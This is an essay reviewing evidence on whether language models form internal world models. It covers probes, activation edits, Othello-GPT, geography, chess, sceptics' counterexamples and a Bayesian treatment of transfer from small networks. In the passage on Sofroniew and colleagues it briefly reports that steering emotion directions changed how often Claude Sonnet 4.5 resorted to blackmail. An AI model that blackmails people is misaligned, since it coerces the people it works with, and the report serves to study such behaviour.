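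Static vectors for articles match Pythia on R² for places and come close to Llama 2 for years. The comparison favors the vectors, because the experimenter chooses the one for the right Paris, whereas a language model has to infer which Paris is meant from the name. The result still shows that a high R² doesn't require a network that computes anything from the name.

The language models compare better with the article vectors when error is measured in kilometres. Pythia has the same R² as the article vectors but about half their median error. R² depends heavily on the largest errors, so it mostly measures how often a method puts a place in the wrong part of the world. Llama 2 locates a typical place three times as accurately as the article vectors.

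Barenholtz argues that the language models' advantage comes mostly from getting the right country or century. Using the average position of places in a country as the prediction for every place there would give an R² of about 0.96. Within countries, Llama 2's predictions had a correlation of only 0.35 with true latitude and 0.23 with true longitude.

Barenholtz's further analysis suggests that these correlations understate what the model encodes. A probe trained on the whole world mostly captures differences between countries, because they account for most of the variation. When he removed country membership from the activations and trained a new probe on the rest, the correlations within countries rose to 0.55 and 0.53. They were still 0.46 and 0.39 after he also removed everything that static word vectors could predict.

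Gurnee and Tegmark also obtained an R² of 0.80 for places in the United States from the same 7-billion-weight model. Country membership can't explain that figure, since all the places are in one country, but state membership might. For places in New York City the R² was only 0.22, so any map the model has is coarse.

A harder test leaves a whole continent out of the data used to fit the probe. Every method Barenholtz tried then did worse than guessing the average position of the omitted places. With the Americas left out, the median error in longitude for Llama 2 was about 150 degrees. This counts against a map that a single linear rule can read everywhere, but the test is unfair to other kinds of map. A linear probe extends a straight line from the continents it was fitted to, so if the model's map is curved, the probe can misplace the Americas even when the map places them correctly.

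The input to Llama 2 is a name, and no simple function of the letters in "Lyon" gives its latitude, so the model did learn some geography, in the ordinary sense, from its training text. The remaining objection is that it may have learned only a bundle of associations for each name. But those associations depend on where the places are. If the network uses them to predict text, it is using an internal state that corresponds to the world, which satisfies the informal definition of a world model. So in geography, "surface statistics" and "a simplified world model" can describe the same thing.

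A more useful question is what the network can do with its map. Showing that it uses a neuron doesn't answer this, because a network that relied on bare associations would use its neurons too. Researchers could run a better test by editing the activations for Lyon so that a probe places it near Warsaw, then checking whether the model now puts Berlin west of Lyon, lists Polish towns nearby and gives longer travel times to Madrid. If one edit had all the right consequences, including those that depend on distance and direction, it would be evidence of a map, like the evidence from Othello. Neither Gurnee and Tegmark nor Barenholtz made such an edit.

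Barenholtz recommends a related control that uses places whose described location conflicts with what their names suggest. For example, a story could put a town with a Polish name in the mountains of Peru. Static vectors would still place the town near Poland, whereas a model that uses the story's description should place it in Peru.

### Worlds that exist only in the prompt

Researchers can avoid the associations in the training text by describing an invented world in the prompt. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (Tehenan, Moya and colleagues, 2025) tested a small Llama 3.2 model on sentences such as "The cup is above the table", made from 61 objects and six spatial relations. Linear probes on the model's activations identified the relation almost perfectly. However, the sentence contains the word "above", so this result is close to recovering the input, and it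 doesn't meet the condition that the world model be learned.

If the model has something like a space, the direction for "diagonally above and to the right" should be the sum of the directions for "above" and "right". Tehenan and colleagues found that the sum and the actual direction differed by a mean of 67 degrees in the full activations, but only 6 degrees after they reduced the activations to a few main directions. Unrelated directions would differ by about 90 degrees, so even the larger figure shows some agreement. The smaller figure overstates the agreement, because the reduction discards much of what the directions don't have in common.

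They also pushed the activations towards one relation or another and report evidence that the model uses these directions. They counted an edit as successful if the output contained the matching word. This can show that the edits affect whether the model writes "above", but a model could pass this test without representing a scene in which the cup is higher than the table. A better test would be to ask about a lamp that the text places above the cup, and see whether the edit also changes the lamp's relation to the table.

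*Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues, 2026) used a world with more structure. Fruits were assigned at random to the squares of a grid, for example a four-by-four grid. A program then wandered between neighbouring squares for 48 to 80 steps and listed the fruits it passed. The model received this list and a few examples of moving two squares to the right, such as "lime" to "fig". It then had to make the same move from another fruit. The model could not have learned from its training text that the lime was two squares from the fig.

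Park and colleagues found in 2025 that when a model is given a long enough list, its activations for the items come to mirror the grid. Lepori and colleagues reported in 2026 that models nevertheless fail at tasks like the two-square move. Matsutani and colleagues later found that models do better if the prompt first includes other grids, each with its own random fruits, list and solved examples. Accuracy rose in nine models from seven families, including recent ones such as Qwen3 and Gemma 4.

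The extra examples didn't improve the map itself. In Qwen3 models with 4 to 14 billion weights, a linear probe could tell which fruits were neighbours about equally well with and without them. To measure how much the models used the map, the researchers erased it from the activations and compared the damage with the effect of erasing a random part of the same size. Relative to the random erasure, erasing the map did more harm when the model had seen other grids first. The examples had also moved the map to a different set of directions in the activations, which may make it easier for later computations to use.

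A network can therefore have an accurate representation and make little use of it. People who presume a world model can cite this result to explain a model's errors, but they then need an intervention to show that the model ever uses the representation.

The co-occurrence objection applies to this small grid too. Its 16 squares form only 24 pairs of neighbours, and the list puts neighbours side by side. Counting which fruits appear next to each other would be enough to reconstruct most of the grid, so the probe's success alone is unimpressive. Moving two squares to the right is harder because it requires a direction that stays the same across the whole grid. Matsutani and colleagues acknowledge that the models' gains come partly from shortcuts, such as ruling out candidates, and describe the models' use of the map as partial.

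Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) studied a larger commercial model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. As Barenholtz recounts, they found directions in its activations that indicate which emotion a character in a story feels, even though the stories avoided naming the emotions. Shifting the activations along these directions changed the model's behaviour, including how often it resorted to blackmail. Barenholtz tested static word vectors on similar stories written by another model, covering 12 emotions. Given one story about a particular emotion and one about a different emotion, the vectors ranked the right story higher about 84% to 88% of the time. Being able to read the emotion from Claude's activations therefore shows little about Claude. The changes in behaviour show more, but they concern a single label, like the reviewer's sentiment, rather than how several things relate to one another.

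### What still depends on the small networks

The beaker experiment is the best direct evidence that a text-trained model uses a representation of several objects. It shows that training on ordinary text can produce more than word associations, and it does not depend on the analogy with Othello. But BART and T5 are old, small models, and the researchers had trained them further on beakers before making the edits. More recent work found geographic maps that are coarse and may consist of associations, and maps of fruit grids that the models only partly use.

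The results also vary by subject. *Probing the Limits of Mathematical World Models in LLMs* examined whether models represent numbers and operations such as addition in ways that match how mathematicians understand them. It reported mixed results, although the models stored a good deal of information about numbers.

Larger models may well do better. Gurnee and Tegmark found more accurate maps in larger Llama 2 models for every dataset, and the R² for New York City rose from 0.22 to 0.36. However, Barenholtz compared static vectors only with models of up to 7 billion weights, so it is unknown how much of the improvement richer associations would explain.

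The claim that current commercial models have world models of most subjects they can discuss therefore still relies heavily on extrapolating from small networks to large ones. Direct evidence would require researchers to edit single facts in a large general model, across many subjects, and show that what it writes next changes in the ways each edit implies.

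## What language models get right and wrong in use

Outsiders can't examine the activations of the strongest commercial models, so most of the evidence about these models comes from their behavior. Their successes are relevant to step 4 of the argument for a presumption, the claim that some world model best explains why language models do well at so many things. Their mistakes are relevant to step 5, the claim that errors are evidence against a world model's accuracy but not its existence.

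### Success where recall is impossible

A model's successes prove little if the answers were in its training text, so the useful cases are ones where they could not have been. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the company's announcement of a model it released in September 2026, reports that the model had already helped to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics, whose solutions were not in any training text. The model also scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games without instructions, in which the player has to work out the controls and the goal by playing.

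Stored word patterns can't explain results like these, but a patchwork of heuristics might explain some of them. Proofs often combine known techniques, so a system that can try many combinations and check each one may need only a shallow grasp of the objects involved. The games are harder to explain this way, because rules learned in training could not have covered a new game unless the training included similar ones. A system could use a general procedure, such as trying each control and noting what changes, but following that procedure means building a model of the game. ARC-AGI-3 therefore comes about as close as behaviour can to showing that a system can form a world model of something new.

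GPT-6 Astra has also played part of the online game World of Warcraft without seeing it. Downing (2026) reports in *ChatGPT-6 Astra plays World of Warcraft 'blind'* that the model worked from the game server's raw messages and from data files. It finished the starting zone for orc characters in 40 minutes without dying. Many websites describe that zone, but the model could not have learned from them where its character was standing at a given moment.

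### What produced the success

Something had to keep track of the character's position, but not necessarily the network. A model that can write and run programs can store a position in a program and look it up later, and a model that reasons at length in writing can copy out a chessboard after every move. The informal definition requires a world model to be an internal state of the network, but behaviour alone doesn't show whether the relevant state was in the activations, the written reasoning or a program.

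Even if the state was internal, predicting text may not have produced it. OpenAI credits GPT-6 Astra's abilities to both initial training and reinforcement learning, and current systems also learn from images. The first two steps of the argument generalize from small next-token predictors to large ones with the same training objective. When a system has also been trained on long tasks with reinforcement learning, its success is weaker evidence that text prediction was enough to produce a world model. It is still evidence that the finished system has one, which may be all a user wants to know.

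A system's performance can mislead people about the source of its knowledge. Someone who saw only the games of QUEEN, a system that plays chess and explains its moves in English, could easily credit its language model with knowledge that comes mostly from a separate chess network. Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, estimate that QUEEN plays about as well as a typical grandmaster. They built it by connecting a language model with little or no chess training to a network from Leela Chess Zero, which reads the board and passes on its activations. At an early stage of training, the version with Leela avoided a mistake on its first move in 74% of chess puzzles, compared with 10% for a version given a written list of the pieces instead.

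Later training can also hide an ability. In November 2024, most language models were terrible at chess, but gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, an older OpenAI model that continued text rather than chatting, played well. Willison (2024), in *OK, I can partly explain the LLM chess weirdness now*, reports the blogger Dynomight's theory that models choose much worse moves when a game is presented as a chat. If so, a chatbot may play badly despite having learned some chess from its training text. Another kind of later training seems to help. *LLM Chess* (2025) tested more than 50 models against an opponent that moved at random. The models trained to reason at length did clearly better than the rest, many of which struggled to finish a game.

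### Two sceptics and their examples

The programmer Yossi Kreinin (2025) bases his argument in *LLMs aren't world models* on failures. He played weak chess moves against a language model, reasoning that it had seen the good ones many times. It replied sensibly until about move 10, when it tried to move a knight that wasn't there. When he tried again in August 2025, the model lost track of the board by move 9.

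His next example comes from image editing. When a partly transparent layer lies over an opaque one, the editor mixes their colours. If the upper layer has opacity α, the result is

α × (upper colour) + (1 − α) × (lower colour).

A model told Kreinin that the "normal" mode of the drawing program Krita uses no formula and displays the upper layer's colour. In a longer exchange, a model agreed with his suggestion that the final picture depends on which layers the program blends first. Drawing programs save time by blending the layers above and below the selected one in advance, so if the model had been right, selecting a different layer would change the picture. When Kreinin pointed this out, the model conceded.

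In another conversation, Kreinin asked the model what would happen if several threads (parts of a program that run at the same time) added items to the same Python list, once Python no longer had the lock that keeps threads from interfering with one another. The model answered that the program could corrupt its own memory, and cited reports of crashes. Kreinin replied that these were bug reports, which suggests that Python's developers don't consider such crashes acceptable. The model didn't change its answer, and he found no way to make it take this into account.

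Kreinin grants that language models learn some things about the world, but he claims that they don't learn a world model "except by accident", and that nobody has grounds for counting on this accident in any broad and defined set of circumstances. He thinks that knowing where the pieces are would help very little in predicting chess moves or commentary. Karvonen's experiments refute this for networks trained only on chess, since his networks learned where the pieces were from the text of games and used this to choose moves. Kreinin's view is more plausible for a general model, because chess makes up a tiny part of its training text and has to share the model's capacity with everything else.

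In mid-2025, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made a similar case in *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models of the world*. He defines world models as "persistent, stable, updatable" internal representations of some set of things, which can leave out details but must be trustworthy. ChatGPT correctly told him that a queen can't jump over a knight, but it attempted that move in a game one of his readers sent him. When he played tic-tac-toe against the chatbot Grok 3 with y and z in place of X and O, he won in four moves, and Grok kept playing without detecting the win. A language model also described the American actor Harry Shearer as British, and Marcus says the answer may change from one day to the next.

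Marcus argues, in part, that nobody can point to a data structure inside a language model, like a record in a database, that holds everything it has learned about one person. This does distinguish language models from ordinary software, but Othello-GPT's creators didn't give it a data structure for the board either, and researchers later found a representation of the board in its activations. Marcus accepts the Othello result as solid. He knew of no similar result for a more complicated game, although Karvonen's chess study had appeared the year before.

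### How the examples have aged

GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro play chess too well to be regularly losing track of their pieces by move 10. Bhaskar and colleagues had newer models play 32 games each against chess programs, and estimated ratings of 2071 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 2201 for Gemini 3.1 Pro on the scale used by the website Lichess, where the median grandmaster has 2730. These results put out of date an assessment that Marcus quoted from the computer scientist Mathieu Acher, who saw no apparent progress at chess among general reasoning models. Acher had got OpenAI's o3 to make an illegal move after only four moves.

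Memorised openings don't explain the improvement either. The positions in Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) come from computer-generated games that begin with six random moves by each side, so they are at least as unfamiliar as the ones Kreinin used. In December 2025, the best model found the single best move in just under 40% of them, whereas random legal moves would be correct in only a few per cent. Five human players, most of them strong, scored between 40% and 75% on a slightly harder sample.

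Epoch AI, however, gave the models each position in writing. So did *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026), which had leading models of February 2026 play one another. The models therefore didn't have to keep track of the pieces, which is where Kreinin's opponent failed. Even so, they sometimes proposed illegal moves, mostly late in the game, and the weaker models did so more often. A summary of *ChessBench* (2026) that Claude wrote in July suggests that illegal moves occurred in up to 8.5% of even the most reliable model's games. The same summary gives Gemini 3.1 Pro a rating of 1149, about a thousand points below Bhaskar's estimate. The rating scales differ, but such a large gap suggests that how a test presents the game also matters.

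*What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026) points out that a conventional chess program has the board built in, whereas a language model has to work out the board from a list of moves. Researchers therefore need to test that ability separately from skill at choosing moves. *Chess-World-Model* (2026) mentions a benchmark that does so by having language models reconstruct the exact final position from the moves. This would be a fairer test of Kreinin's complaint than a chess rating.

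The blending and Python conversations are hard to check, because each was a single exchange with a model that Kreinin doesn't name. He expected that such examples would often stop working on later models and that people would disagree about why. Enthusiasts would credit a better model, while sceptics would suspect that developers had trained it on similar questions.

His forecasts have had mixed results. He predicted that language models would never manage large code bases on their own, because that would require a model of the program. This forecast has held up worst, since coding agents now make changes across large programs with little supervision. OpenAI also quotes the company behind Devin, one of these agents, praising GPT-6 Astra's understanding of code bases. His prediction that models would never stop making things up has held so far. His prediction that they would always fail basic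 questions on a subject if the questions were new looks doubtful after ARC-AGI-3.

Kreinin also predicted a breakthrough that would let machines build models of unfamiliar worlds in general, and an argument over whether the result would still count as a language model. If reinforcement learning produced the success on ARC-AGI-3, his claim about learning from text could still be true, even though several of his product forecasts have failed.

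### One mistake and many

A single mistake is consistent with almost any hypothesis about a model's internal workings. When a model tries to move a knight from an empty square, it may have no internal representation of the board, it may have a wrong one, or it may be using a correct one badly, as one of the chess networks seemed to do.

Further questions could help show whether the model is using one wrong board or separate rules. Suppose someone asks it what stands on the empty square, which squares the knight attacks and what the whole board looks like. If every answer includes the same nonexistent knight, one wrong board is the better explanation, because unrelated rules would be unlikely to produce the same error. If the model draws the square empty but still lists the knight's attacks, separate rules are a better explanation.

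Some consistent mistakes repeat errors in the training data. If many websites called Harry Shearer British, rules learned separately from those websites would all contain the same error. Consistency is therefore most informative when the questions are very different and people have rarely written down the answers. Scattered mistakes are ambiguous too, because a network can have one good model and use it unreliably, as the best of the taxi networks did.

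Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *World Models and Consistent Mistakes in LLMs*, looked for these patterns in GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The model made the same mistakes when they rephrased a question or asked it in another language. But when substantially different questions depended on the same information, its answers often disagreed. They conclude that its responses may not reflect a single universal world model.

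The agreement across languages, like Andrew Ng's multilingual example, is evidence against surface statistics but only weak evidence against a patchwork. The disagreement between answers to different questions counts against a single store of facts that every answer draws on. Either a patchwork or a collection of local world models that don't always match could produce it. Marcus's example of the actor whose nationality changes also involves answers that disagree, so it supports his view better than the illegal chess moves do.

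### Counting pulleys

Robertson and Wolff (2025), in *LLM world models are mental*, found mistakes that are consistent but don't suggest a world model. They gave four models from 2023 and 2024 the drawing code for diagrams of pulley systems and asked for each system's mechanical advantage, the factor by which it reduces the force needed to lift a weight. The true values ranged from 1 to 5, and some systems had extra pulleys that only redirected the rope.

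GPT-4o did best, but it gave the exact value only 26% of the time, and guessing among the five values would be right 20% of the time. Its estimates still tended to rise with the true values. For all four models, the number of pulleys predicted the estimates better than any other feature, while rope thickness and ceiling height made no detectable difference. The models seem to have relied mainly on the rule that more pulleys mean more mechanical advantage. This rule produces related errors because it overrates every system with redundant pulleys.

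Researchers need other kinds of questions to distinguish a rule for counting pulleys from a wrong model of how ropes transmit force. A wrong model would also affect predictions about how far the weight rises when someone pulls a metre of rope, or what happens if the rope snaps at a certain point, while the counting rule doesn't apply to either question.

Robertson and Wolff also changed their question. They first paired each working pulley system with a jumble of the same parts, and the models picked the working one 81% of the time. They then replaced the jumbles with systems that looked properly connected but transferred no force to the weight. The two models they could still test picked the working system 51% of the time, about the same as guessing. Getting a pair right also didn't make a model more likely to get it right again when the two systems swapped places. The models could apparently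 recognise disorder and count pulleys without being able to follow the force along the rope, as we would expect if their world models were patchworks. Newer models may do better.

### Similar mistakes in people

An older essay, *LLMs Don't Have a Coherent Model of the World*, judges language models against an ideal reasoner who bases every answer on one consistent world model. People don't meet that standard either. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, gave 142 people and 46 language models short everyday scenarios to complete. In one, coffee is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and the question is whether the coffee gets warmer or colder. The correct answer is "colder", and 79% of people chose it. When the scenario had stew instead of coffee, fewer than 1% chose "colder", although the stew was also on the table.

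The models had trouble with many of the same kinds of questions as people. Across 22 groups of questions, the results of Gemma 4 12B, a small Google model, correlated at 0.89 with people's accuracy. For example, both did better when the question put Chicago north of Ali than when it put a painting there, although turning around doesn't change the compass direction of either. Carelessness doesn't explain the human errors, because people in a second group tended to repeat their wrong answers when they saw the same question again, and some justified them in writing.

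Most people know how stoves work, and would see the mistake about the stew if someone pointed it out. Errors that depend on irrelevant details therefore show only that a person didn't use their model of stoves to answer, not that they don't have one. Anyone who concludes from such errors that a language model has no model of stoves should explain why the same reasoning doesn't apply to people.

Studdiford and Lupyan also examined attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another, in the models whose internals they could access. Some heads affected the answer mainly when a relation that mattered changed, such as "north" becoming "south". Others affected it mainly when an irrelevant detail changed, such as a painting becoming a mountain. Switching off the detail-sensitive heads in Gemma 4 12B quickly made its answers less like people's. Switching off the relation-sensitive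 heads had less effect than switching off heads at random. Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that both people and language models answer such questions largely by matching patterns, but don't rule out that either also has world models.

The experiment is good evidence about what makes the models' answers resemble people's, but weaker evidence about what produces the correct answers. Switching off a head removes everything it contributes, and a head that responds to a change of object may also carry information that a model of the scene would need, such as which object is on the stove.

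The strongest models in the study made fewer of these mistakes. GPT-5.2 scored 87% and DeepSeek-R1 scored 90%, while people averaged 71%, and the two models' answers resembled people's less. This could mean that they have more abstract world models or better patterns, but Studdiford and Lupyan couldn't examine the models' activations to find out which.

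## How far the evidence should raise the probability of a world model

The networks that researchers understand best are small ones trained on board games, while the models people argue about were trained on a large share of everything ever written. People who cite Othello-GPT as evidence about ChatGPT are reasoning by analogy, and so are sceptics who cite the small networks trained on taxi routes. Both sides lose evidence if small networks are a poor guide to large ones. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025), in *Large Language Models*, call the evidence for world models "at best mixed" and warn economists not to treat a model's errors as noise around an accurate world model. The two examples they describe most fully are small networks, one trained on taxi routes and the other on planetary orbits.

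### What carries over from small networks

Othello-GPT and a large language model trained on text are both transformers that learned by predicting the next token. Neither had direct access to what its tokens describe, such as an Othello board or the city of Lyon. Othello-GPT alone is enough to refute the claim that next-token training can't produce anything beyond surface statistics, and that refutation doesn't depend on an analogy with larger models.

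The analogy between toy models and large ones matters for the further claim that large models have formed world models of the subjects they write about. Millière and Buckner point out that toy models may differ from large ones in architecture, training objective, data and size. Not all of these differences weaken the analogy.

Othello is a closed game in which the moves determine the board. Text describes an open world, and does so selectively. For example, people mention that a cup broke but rarely that it stayed on the shelf. This selectivity counts against the analogy between Othello-GPT and language models, since the championship and taxi networks did badly when their data covered only sensible behaviour. But text also has the advantage of stating some facts outright, such as the rules of Othello, the distance from Lyon to Paris and the law of gravitation, whereas Othello-GPT's training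 data did not include the rules of the game.

Othello-GPT could also devote all its weights to one game. A general model has to divide its weights among thousands of subjects, which leaves less room for a detailed model of any one subject unless subjects can share weights. *MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) tested for such sharing by training networks like Othello-GPT on two games at once. One variant removed trapped discs instead of flipping them and had different rules for legal moves. The networks predicted each game almost as well as networks trained on that game alone, and they didn't build two separate boards. The directions for editing one game's board worked nearly as well on the other's.

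In another pair, both games had ordinary Othello rules, but one used a scrambled vocabulary, so the same token stood for different squares in each game. The directions for the two boards at first looked unrelated. After Chawla and colleagues rotated one set to fit the other, the two sets had a similarity of 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions fitted the same way. This supports the analogy by showing that networks can reuse structure across tasks, though two games on the same board have far more in common than tax law and cookery.

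Language and Othello seem to share much less. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven kinds of language model on Othello, with and without earlier training on ordinary text. With 200,000 random games, all seven made more illegal moves if they had been trained on text first. LLaMA-2's error rate was 33.4% with the text training and 16.9% without it. With the full set of random games, every model's error rate fell below 0.1% either way. Training on related tasks helped more in *From Word to World*, where language models that learned to simulate several text-based environments together mostly did better than models trained on one environment each. The exception was an environment that had little in common with the rest.

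A bigger network has room for a more accurate world model, but also for more rules of thumb. Yuan and Søgaard found that larger versions of the same model made fewer illegal moves. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) found that inconsistencies were much less common in the most capable models. An inconsistent model might, for example, give an event a 60% probability but refuse a bet on it at odds of 2 to 1. Better world models would reduce such inconsistencies, but a larger and better-matched set of rules might too.

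### Arguing from one network to another

Researchers have no settled principle for deciding when a finding in one network applies to another. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, notes that nobody can yet say what a representative sample of language models would be. He followed one simple mechanism, attention to the previous token, through nine training runs at each of four model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. The mechanism tended to appear after about two billion tokens of training at every size and was stronger in larger models, but its position in the network varied. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023), an analysis of GPT-2 Small on a toy task led to accurate predictions about a more complex task in GPT-2 Medium.

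These results are encouraging, but the mechanisms are much simpler than a world model, and all the networks are small by current standards. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists as an open question whether conclusions transfer between families of models. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) says that work on small networks may apply directly to large ones if different networks learn the same mechanisms, but that much of this work may be wasted if they don't.

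Physicists have a harder version of this problem. Stephen Hawking predicted that black holes emit radiation, but it would be far too faint to detect, so experimenters look for a counterpart in fluids that trap sound the way a black hole traps light. Crowther, Linnemann and Wüthrich (2018), in *What we cannot learn from analogue experiments*, argue that finding one can't confirm Hawking's prediction. To apply the result to black holes, one must assume that the theory behind the prediction describes them, which is what is in doubt. *On the Limits of Experimental Knowledge* (2019) concedes that the inference is circular in a sense, but warns that the objection can lead to scepticism about inductive reasoning in general.

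Crowther and colleagues restrict their objection to systems that nobody can test directly, but anyone who has a language model's weights can probe and edit the model. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment on two models with 7 billion weights each, using stories like the one about Maxi's chocolate. Linear probes could read what a character believed separately from what was true, and steering the activations along the probes' directions changed how well the models answered questions about beliefs. Such a test is better evidence about the models people use than another board-game experiment would be, because the models it tests are much more similar to the ones people use.

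### An illustrative calculation

How far this evidence should raise the probability depends heavily on how well small networks predict large ones. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a reader starts with a probability of 0.20 (odds of 1 to 4) for the hypothesis that a large language model has a simplified world model of some subject. The reader then learns that small networks trained on games turned out to have world models. If small networks are a guide to large ones, the probability of this finding is 0.9 when the hypothesis is true and 0.09 when it is false. If they are no guide, it is 0.5 in both cases.

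Suppose first that the reader is certain that small networks are a guide. The likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the evidence favours the hypothesis, is 0.9 / 0.09 = 10. Multiplying the starting odds by 10 gives 2.5 to 1, a probability of 0.71. If the reader thinks there is only a 50% chance that small networks are a guide, the ratio is

(0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.70 / 0.295 ≈ 2.4,

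and the probability rises only to 0.37. The last column of the table replaces the experiments with perfect ones: if small networks are a guide, success is certain when the hypothesis is true and impossible when it is false.

| Chance that small networks are a guide | Likelihood ratio | Probability of the hypothesis | Probability with perfect experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
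| 90% | 6.6 | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| 50% | 2.4 | 0.37 | 0.43 |
| 20% | 1.4 | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| 0% | 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

If a reader is 50% sure that small networks are a guide to large ones, perfect experiments would raise the probability of a world model only from 0.37 to 0.43. Becoming 90% sure would raise it to 0.62, even with the existing experiments. Two people can therefore accept every result in the Othello papers and still disagree widely about ChatGPT. More experiments on board games would do little to narrow that disagreement, but research on which findings carry over to large models could.

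The starting odds matter too. A reader who began at even odds would end at a probability of 0.91 if they were certain that small networks are a guide, and at 0.70 if they gave that a 50% chance.

The sceptic's reaction is also partly justified, because it can be reasonable to doubt an analogy when it leads to a conclusion that seemed unlikely. For the reader who began at 0.20, the success had a probability of about 0.25 if small networks are a guide and 0.50 if they aren't, so learning of it should lower this reader's probability that they are a guide from 50% to about 34%.

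The right figure for relevance will vary by subject. It should be higher for where characters are in a story than for the path of a spilled drink.

The figure of 0.09 is also debatable, because it lumps together all the alternatives to a simplified world model. Finding a board in Othello-GPT would be very surprising if networks learned only surface statistics, but less so if they learned patchworks, since Othello-GPT updates its board with many local rules. If a patchwork gave the success a probability of 0.45, the likelihood ratio would be only 2, even for someone certain that small networks are a guide, and the hypothesis would end up with a probability of 0.33.

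### What each hypothesis predicts

The next table compares what the four hypotheses lead us to expect from each kind of evidence.

| Evidence | Surface statistics only | Patchwork of heuristics | Simplified world model | Coherent world model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probing for a hidden state | Works only as far as word counts allow | Works for some parts | Works, with gaps and distortions | Works throughout |
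| Editing one fact in the activations | No orderly effect | Some related predictions change and others don't | Most related predictions change together | All related predictions change correctly |
| Detours and other unfamiliar sequences | Failure | Failure wherever no rule applies | Errors that one wrong map would explain | Success |
| Different questions about one fact | Answers follow common wording | Answers often conflict | Answers mostly agree, even when wrong | Answers agree and are right |
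| Tasks unlike anything in the training data | Failure | Success if known rules happen to combine | Success where the model keeps the relevant structure | Success |

Edits to a network's internal states are the best evidence that it has learned more than surface statistics. A network that had stored only which tokens occur together would have no representation of an Othello board or beakers to edit. Probes alone are weaker evidence, because they can also recover the rough locations of cities from static word vectors, which are built from word co-occurrence. Surface statistics still influence what large models do. "Embers of Autoregression" reports that GPT-4 decoded a simple code correctly 51% of the time when the answer was a probable sentence, but only 13% of the time when it was an improbable one. Reasoning models do much better, though the probability of the answer still affects them.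 Surface statistics are therefore part of the explanation, but it is no longer credible that they are all of it.

To tell a patchwork from a simplified world model, researchers need either single edits to a model's internal state that have many consequences, or errors that one wrong world model would explain. Othello-GPT passed the editing test, but few researchers have tried anything comparable on large models. Several results favour a patchwork in particular subjects. Some models judged pulley systems by counting the pulleys, and GPT-4o gave conflicting answers to different questions about the same facts. Van Duijn and colleagues cite a 2025 study that found language models doing arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", each of which handles a narrow numerical pattern. For most subjects, it is still unclear which hypothesis is right.

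Consistency tests distinguish a simplified world model from a coherent one. The Othello network trained on random games did very well on them, but the championship network and the taxi networks did not, and an adversary eventually got every chess network to make an illegal move. The results also depend on the length of the sequences tested. When Vafa and colleagues compared only the next turn after two routes to the same intersection, the taxi network trained on random walks scored 100% for compression, but it scored 50% when they compared longer sequences. If networks have trouble modeling one street grid coherently, they seem unlikely to have a coherent model of most of what people write about.

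### Evidence with a common cause

We can multiply the likelihood ratios from different experiments only if the results are independent of one another, both assuming the hypothesis is true and assuming it is false. The probes and edits on Othello-GPT concern the same network, and many later studies use the same game. If these networks learn the board because the list of moves completely determines it, this one cause explains all the successes, and each new success adds little evidence.

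Suppose five experiments on small game-playing networks all succeed, and there is a 50% chance that such networks are a guide to large ones. All five experiments share this one uncertainty, so the ratio of 2.37 can't be multiplied in separately for each. If small networks are no guide, and whatever made one experiment succeed made the others succeed too, the probability of all five succeeding is still 0.5. The combined ratio then can't exceed 0.70 / 0.25 = 2.8, and the probability of the hypothesis can't rise from 0.20 to more than 0.41, however many such experiments there are. Raising 2.37 to the fifth power would instead give a ratio of about 75 and a probability of 0.95.

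Dardashti, Hartmann and colleagues (2016), in *Hawking Radiation and Analogue Experiments*, proved a similar limit for black holes. In their model, experiments on fluids bear on black holes only through a shared assumption, that physics at extremely high frequencies makes no significant difference to the radiation. Let *x* be the probability of this assumption before the experiments. Let *m*₁ be the probability that the theory of black holes is adequate if the assumption is true, and *m*₀ the probability if it is false. No number of successful experiments can raise the probability of the theory by more than

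(1 − *x*)(*m*₁ − *m*₀).

If *x* is 0.5, *m*₁ is 0.9 and *m*₀ is 0.1, the limit is 0.4. In the cases Dardashti and colleagues plotted, three or four successes were enough to get close to the limit when *x* started above 0.5.

They also proved that, when the shared assumption is more likely than not, an experiment provides less information about black holes the more confident people already were in the theory of the fluid. For language models, this suggests looking for world models where many people expect to find none, because finding one in another board game would be less informative.

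Failures can also share a cause. All three taxi networks learned the same map of Manhattan, and a model that gives the wrong answer to ten rewordings of one question may have made only one mistake.

### Whether any failure could count

Someone who presumes that a language model has "some world model, perhaps partly wrong" can explain any failure by saying either that the world model was wrong or that the network used it badly. Critics object that this makes the claim impossible to refute.

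The defender is right that a language model's errors don't prove that it lacks a world model. Millière and Buckner explain that, on mainstream philosophical theories, an activation pattern represents something only if it carries information about that thing, influences behaviour in a way relevant to the task, and could misrepresent it. But to misrepresent a board, a network has to represent something specific and false about it, and that false representation should also affect the network's other answers.

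Vaguer claims are more likely to be true because they rule out less. Consider three claims about a model that has processed a long story: it represents the location of every object, it represents the locations of the main objects, and it contains some information about some of the objects. Each claim follows from the one before it, so it is at least as probable. The weakest claim is almost certainly true of any current model, but it wouldn't help anyone decide whether to trust the model's answer about where a character's keys are.

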